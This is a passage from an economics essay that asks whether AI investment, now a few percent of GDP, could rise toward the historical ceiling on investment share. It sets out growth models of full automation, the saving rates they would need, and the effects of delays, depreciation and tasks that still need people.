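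Timing explains part of the gap. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies' quarterly spending rose by nearly 60% between the first quarter and the third. If American AI investment grew at the same rate, it had reached about 1.3% of GDP by the autumn. The research firm TS Lombard estimates a higher share, about 2% for the whole of 2026 (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*).

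The United States imports much of its AI equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that American firms design most AI chips but factories in Asia make most of them. A server imported from Taiwan counts fully as American investment, but the import cancels it out in GDP. AI spending therefore adds less to American growth than the headline figures suggest.

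AI may already be displacing other investment. Carpinelli and colleagues find that information technology accounted for more than all of the growth in American private fixed investment in each of the first three quarters of 2025, so other private fixed investment shrank overall. AI wasn't necessarily the cause, since high interest rates would also have held back housing.

The companies also have less of their own money left to spend. Fitzgerald reports that free cash flow, the cash a business has left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion for the four largest spenders over the latest twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier. He also reports that it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. To keep increasing their spending at this pace, the companies will have to rely more on lenders and shareholders, as the railways did.

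### How much room is left

Raising AI spending from 2.4% of GDP to the historical ceiling of 45% would multiply its share by 19, a little over four doublings, but would require all other investment to stop. The table compares this with two less extreme cases, assuming GDP grows 5% a year in dollars.

| Other investment | Highest AI share of GDP | Multiple of 2.4% | Doublings | Years if spending doubles annually | Years if spending grows 60% a year |
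|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappears | 45% | 19 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Continues at 20% of GDP | 25% | 10 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Falls to 11%, with total investment still 22% | 11% | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The first case is impossible in practice, because about a sixth of American GDP goes to replacing capital that wears out. In the second, total investment would rise by 23 percentage points of GDP. The American government shifted a larger share of GDP than that between 1941 and 1943, but it had idle factories and rationing, and the country was at war. The third case needs no extra saving, but AI would have to take over half of current American investment.

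If we start from the American part of AI spending, about 1.3% of GDP, each row gains roughly one more doubling. There is also more room to grow worldwide, since the nine companies' $957 billion is less than 1% of world GDP.

Once AI spending reached its highest possible share of GDP, a firm that had been doubling its budget every year could increase it by only around 5% a year, in line with GDP, unless AI had made the economy grow faster.

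### Why computing power could keep growing

The ceiling limits spending, but each dollar buys more computing power every year. Berg and Ho assume that computing power per dollar rises by 30% a year, and Aschenbrenner assumes about 35%. If spending grew by 5% a year and chips improved by 30%, the computing power that firms bought each year would still grow by about 36%, doubling every two and a quarter years. That is much slower than the 160% a year that the same improvement in chips would give while spending was doubling annually.

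Firms' total computing capacity also depends on how long they keep their machines. Google expects its servers to last about six years. After six years of level spending, each new server would replace an old one. If computing per dollar grew 30% a year, the new server would deliver almost five times as much computing for the same money.

A rush to buy could raise prices and offset some of this gain. Soto and colleagues find that the cost of computing on AI chips has fallen steeply in recent years, but that the high-bandwidth memory these chips need is becoming a bottleneck.

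## What growth models with AI make of the ceiling

At today's capital-output ratio, no investment share could make growth explosive. Full automation might change the ratio, because firms could then invest in AI workers, which may cost far less than the output they produce. In a model by Erdil and Besiroglu, explosive growth requires a saving rate of only 20% under full automation. Less favourable assumptions raise the required rate to 76%, far above the historical ceiling.

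### The saving rate an AI workforce would need

The model starts from a standard production function,

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3,

where Y is yearly output, L is the number of workers (human or artificial), K is the value of all other capital and A is productivity. The exponents mean that 1% more workers raise output by 0.7%, and 1% more capital raises it by 0.3%. After full automation, firms can build workers for c dollars each. If the economy saves a fraction s of output and spends a fraction f of that on AI workers, it adds sfY/c workers and s(1 − f)Y of other capital a year.

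Growth is fastest when f is 0.7, the same as the exponent on workers. The economy then holds $7 of AI workers for every $3 of other capital, so L/K is 7/(3c), and everything grows at the same rate as K, which is 0.3sY/K before depreciation. Substituting for Y and L gives

growth = 0.3 × (7/3)^0.7 × A × s × c^(−0.7).

American output, employment and capital in 2019 imply that A is about 2,337. The rule becomes

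growth ≈ 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7) − depreciation.

Erdil and Besiroglu put c at $15,000, based on a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power, 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the price of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip. At that cost, growth before depreciation is 1.5 × s, where s is the saving rate, so 30% growth before depreciation needs a saving rate of 20%. If the whole stock wears out at 30% a year, 30% growth after depreciation needs 60% growth before it, and so a saving rate of 40%. They note that East Asian countries have reached that rate.

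The 1.5 is yearly output per dollar of capital, with AI workers counted as capital. It corresponds to a capital-output ratio of about 0.67, compared with 3 today. Explosive growth in this model therefore comes mostly from cheap AI workers and does not require an unusual saving rate.

At the historical ceiling of 45%, the cost per worker, c, must be below about $48,000 if nothing wears out, or $18,000 with 30% depreciation. An H100 costs $30,000 and, at the utilisation the estimate assumes, does the work of about 1.6 brains, so the chip alone costs nearly $19,000 per worker, slightly over the lower limit. With 30% depreciation, that requires a saving rate of 47%, before adding the cost of a robot body.

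Estimates of the brain's computing power are also very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times higher, c is $150,000 and the economy would have to save its entire output, even with no depreciation. But chips get cheaper, and if the price of computing halves every two and a half years, c would fall to $48,000 after about four years and $18,000 after less than eight. The ceiling would then delay explosive growth by some years.

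### What delays do to the result

New factories and data centres take time to plan and build. Erdil and Besiroglu represent this by letting actual investment catch up gradually with saving. If the average delay is T years, their equations for the growth rate g reduce to

g × (1 + gT) = 1.5 × s

when there is no depreciation. A saving rate of 20%, which would have given 30% growth, gives only 19% with a three-year delay. Adding depreciation replaces the first g with g plus the depreciation rate. The table gives the saving rate needed for 30% growth at two costs per AI worker.

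| Assumptions | c = $15,000 | c = $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No depreciation or delay | 20% | 32% |
| 30% depreciation | 40% | 65% |
| Three-year delay | 38% | 61% |
| Both | 76% | 123% |

With both problems, the cheaper workers would require a saving rate no large economy has come near, and the more expensive ones would require saving more than the economy produces. At a saving rate of 45%, the cheaper workers would still allow growth of about 16% a year. But assuming that all capital depreciates by 30% a year is harsh. If only the AI workers depreciated that fast and other capital lost 5% a year, the required saving rate without delays would be 35%.

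Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix treats delays as a minor issue, but it uses the wrong number for output per dollar of capital. It gives 2/3 per year, while their main figures imply 1.5. Since 2/3 is the reciprocal of 1.5, they seem to have used the capital-output ratio by mistake. If 2/3 were right, growth of 30% would need a saving rate of 45% even without depreciation or delay. The correct figure makes growth faster, but it also makes shorter delays matter. Their rule of thumb is that a delay has a substantial effect when it is much longer than 18 months, and using 1.5 reduces the 18 months to 8.

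### How fast machines could build more machines

A single production function counts a block of flats and a lathe as the same kind of capital, although only the lathe helps make more machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, avoids this by using input-output tables, which are official statistics on what each industry buys from the others.

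Binder assumes full automation with no other new technology, and at first assumes that nobody consumes anything. Each industry's output then goes to other industries as materials, replaces worn-out equipment or adds new equipment. The maximum growth rate is the highest rate at which all industries can grow together while producing enough for all three uses. With only one industry, the calculation would reduce to the accumulation rule with an investment share of 100%.

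*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that American production methods allow output to grow at a maximum rate of 0.56 a year, compounded continuously, which doubles it every 1.2 years. This includes the cost of computing and of robots at $30,000 each. Running every plant around the clock, as in a war, raises the rate to 0.79, but costlier mining and energy and construction delays lower it to 0.59. A later part of the paper gives each industry its own delay and finds a similar effect.

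These rates are much higher than the 28% that the accumulation rule gives for an economy that invests everything at today's ratio. The fastest-growing economy has a different mix of industries, with little housing or retail and a lot of heavy industry. Machinery is 17% of its output, compared with 1% of American output today, and construction is 20%, compared with 5%.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output, and leaving the rest for consumption, would double every 20 months. If growth is roughly proportional to the share reinvested, an economy limited to 45% would grow at a continuous rate of 0.27 a year once delays and costlier resources are included. That compounds to about 30% a year, almost exactly the threshold for explosive growth. Growth would be a little lower if the 45% also had to pay for replacing worn-out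 machines.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year using current physical technology. The most recent doubling took six years. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made a similar argument in a 2023 interview. Robots could multiply this quickly without straining the ceiling, because robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The expensive part is what the robots would work with, such as factories, metals and power stations.

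### The first doubling

Today's economy is a long way from that mix of industries. Suppose it diverts a share i of its output each year to a new automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate g. If k is the capital-output ratio, the sector's output matches that of the old economy, so total output has doubled, after

(1/g) × ln(1 + gk/i) years.

With g at 0.56 and k at 3, diverting 13% of output, roughly the share Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, doubles total output in 4.7 years. Diverting 45% takes 2.8 years, and diverting 0.1% takes 13 years. The share has so little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm. Halving it delays the doubling by at most 1.2 years, the time the automated sector needs to double.

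The historical ceiling still matters, because the formula assumes that the automated sector consumes nothing. Once the sector is half of the economy, its reinvestment alone is half of all output. The total investment share therefore ends up above 45% even when the old economy diverts only 0.1%. When the old economy diverts 13%, the total passes 45% about a year before output doubles.

Binder has also modelled the switch across 71 industries. Consumption in the model cannot fall below today's level, so actual saving can start below the rates in the table. Energy output is the best single measure of progress, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. The table gives the years until energy output doubles if plants run around the clock.

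| Saving rate | No construction delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 70% or more | 2.4 | 4.1 | about 5.6 |

At the historical ceiling, the results would be close to those for 50%. With a half-year delay, raising the investment share from 30% to 50% shortens the first doubling by only a year. The total time saved then grows, since the second doubling takes 3.2 years at 30% and 2.3 years at 50%.

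Saving more than about 70% adds nothing because the economy cannot turn the extra savings into machines. A hairdresser who gives up holidays frees some labour and fuel, but that does not produce a machine tool. The industries that make machine tools are small and have to build up their own capacity first. Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction until then. The investment share could therefore rise in dollars without investors getting much more equipment.

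Semiconductor plants may be a tighter constraint than the model suggests. The model has only 71 industries and groups the most advanced chip factories with the rest of electronics, so it would not show a shortage of those factories.

### Would people save more than 45%?

In a standard growth model, the saving rate that maximizes long-run consumption equals capital's share of income. The economist Edmund Phelps called this the golden rule in 1961. When capital earns a third of income, saving 45% is too much, because the extra machines cost more to maintain than they add to output. Trammell and Korinek calculate that full automation would raise capital's share from 33% to 95% if land and natural resources earned the other 5%. The golden rule saving rate would then also be 95%.

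That isn't a forecast, because the golden rule ignores how long people have to wait for the extra consumption. Frank Ramsey's theory of saving takes the wait into account. If G is the growth rate with everything reinvested, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, the best growth rate is

(G − ρ) ÷ η.

The saving rate is roughly this growth rate divided by G. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most estimates of η are between 1 and 2. If ρ is close to zero, people should save between half and all of their output. In the series' example, the growth rate falls from 0.59 to 0.32, which corresponds to a saving rate of 54%.

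The saving rate drops below the ceiling fairly easily. It is 42% when G is 0.59, η is 2 and ρ is 0.1. People who expect to be far richer soon have a good reason to consume more now, and η measures this wish to smooth consumption over time. If they also fear that war or expropriation will take their wealth, ρ rises and they save even less.

However, a high saving rate would require less sacrifice than in the past. The world now consumes about 74% of its output. If output quadrupled while consumption doubled, consumption would fall to 37% of output and the investment share would rise to 63%. China's consumption also grew during its investment boom, but its output never grew at close to these rates.

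Rivalry between states could also push saving up. In an example from the series, two countries of equal size can each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the other's industrial output after two years. Binder expects competition to make countries and companies reinvest most of what they produce. But countries might spend it on weapons instead, as the Soviet Union did.

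Saving also depends on who receives the income. Trammell and Korinek point out that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital income, so automation could raise saving by shifting income to owners of capital. In Caballero's (2026) model, this shift can sustain a permanently richer economy, but reaching it requires a period of optimistic share prices. Saving could instead fall if most capital belongs to retired people who want to spend it.

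Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, examine a problem that could arise earlier. Workers' saving helps pay for automation, but automation can take away their wages. An economy reaches "breakaway" when saving from capital and AI labour income alone can pay for further automation.

Suppose that owners of capital and AI labour receive half of all income and save 40% of it, while workers save 10% of theirs. Total saving is then 25% of output, and owners supply 20 percentage points of that. If continued automation costs 23% of output, it still depends on workers' savings. Once the owners' share of income reaches 60%, they save 24% of output and can fund automation alone. Edhan and Hellman show that such a shift in income can bring breakaway closer even when the latest step in automation reduces total output.

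Breakaway can happen without the economy passing the historical ceiling. Even if the owners in this example received all income, the saving rate would be only 40%. It would exceed 45% only if the owners chose to save more than that, or if a government made them.

### The $25 trillion gap

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer model of AI and growth in which an imaginary planner chooses how much to save and how much to invest in AI to give people the most valuable consumption over time. Although the model includes costs of expanding capital quickly, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the model's best AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output.

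The planner would have invested about 66 times as much as the five American companies that Wachter and Wachter track actually spent that year. Adding the model's AI investment, 24% of output, to the world's existing investment would bring the total to about 50% of output, although much of the AI investment in the model replaces conventional investment.

The world pays workers about $50 trillion a year. If AI could take over all of that work, the planner might be justified in spending trillions to bring full automation forward by even a year. Potlogea and Ho allowed for AI companies' inability to capture all the benefits of their research, but this barely changed the result. When they also assumed that investors faced a 50% chance that no more than 30% of tasks could ever be automated, the best investment fell to about 15% of world output.

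They take the remaining gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, while admitting they cannot fully explain it. The gap may be better evidence against the model, because Epoch AI describes an immediate jump to 20% of world output as unrealistic, and the model assumes AI can replace workers in every task without needing robots.

Wachter and Wachter start from companies' spending and ask what the companies would have to believe for it to make sense. In their model, the investment planned through 2027 is justified if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7. Without further advances, that rise adds only 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030, but further advances could raise this to 58 points. Companies can therefore be spending sensibly without expecting full automation soon.

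### When some work still needs people

All the saving rates above assume full or nearly full automation. If some tasks still need people, capital has diminishing returns again.

How soon this matters depends on how easily the economy can substitute other tasks for the scarce ones. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could rise if machines became practically unlimited on automated tasks and displaced workers moved to the remaining ones. If 10% of tasks still need people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output could rise 100-fold. If 25% of tasks still need people and the elasticity is one third, the same formula gives an eightfold rise, enough for about eight years of growth at 30%.

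Assuming practically unlimited AI labour is generous. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in existence when they wrote could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers. Supplying practically unlimited labour would first take enormous investment, and the historical ceiling could slow that investment.

Potlogea and Ho find that bottlenecks have surprisingly little effect in GATE. Growth can exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. Even after they add research spillovers, investor uncertainty and workers who cannot change tasks, growth reaches 12% when 40% of tasks are automated.

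Jones and Tonetti (2026) give more reason for caution because they start from the historical record. In their model, the tasks that improve most slowly hold back the whole economy. When they freeze the set of automated tasks, productivity growth falls sharply, even though existing machines keep improving. Past growth depended on both automating new tasks and improving machines. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues that automating new tasks fast enough could still produce explosive growth, but that the acceleration might take decades if the economy barely meets the conditions for it.

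Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), objects that the industrial calculations show an explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder responds to the bottleneck problem by arguing that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then machines would probably be able to do that task too. The 20-fold figure assumes that everyone can move to the remaining task. If that task is surgery or maintaining chip-making equipment, most people would need years of training, and investing a larger share of GDP would not make them available sooner.
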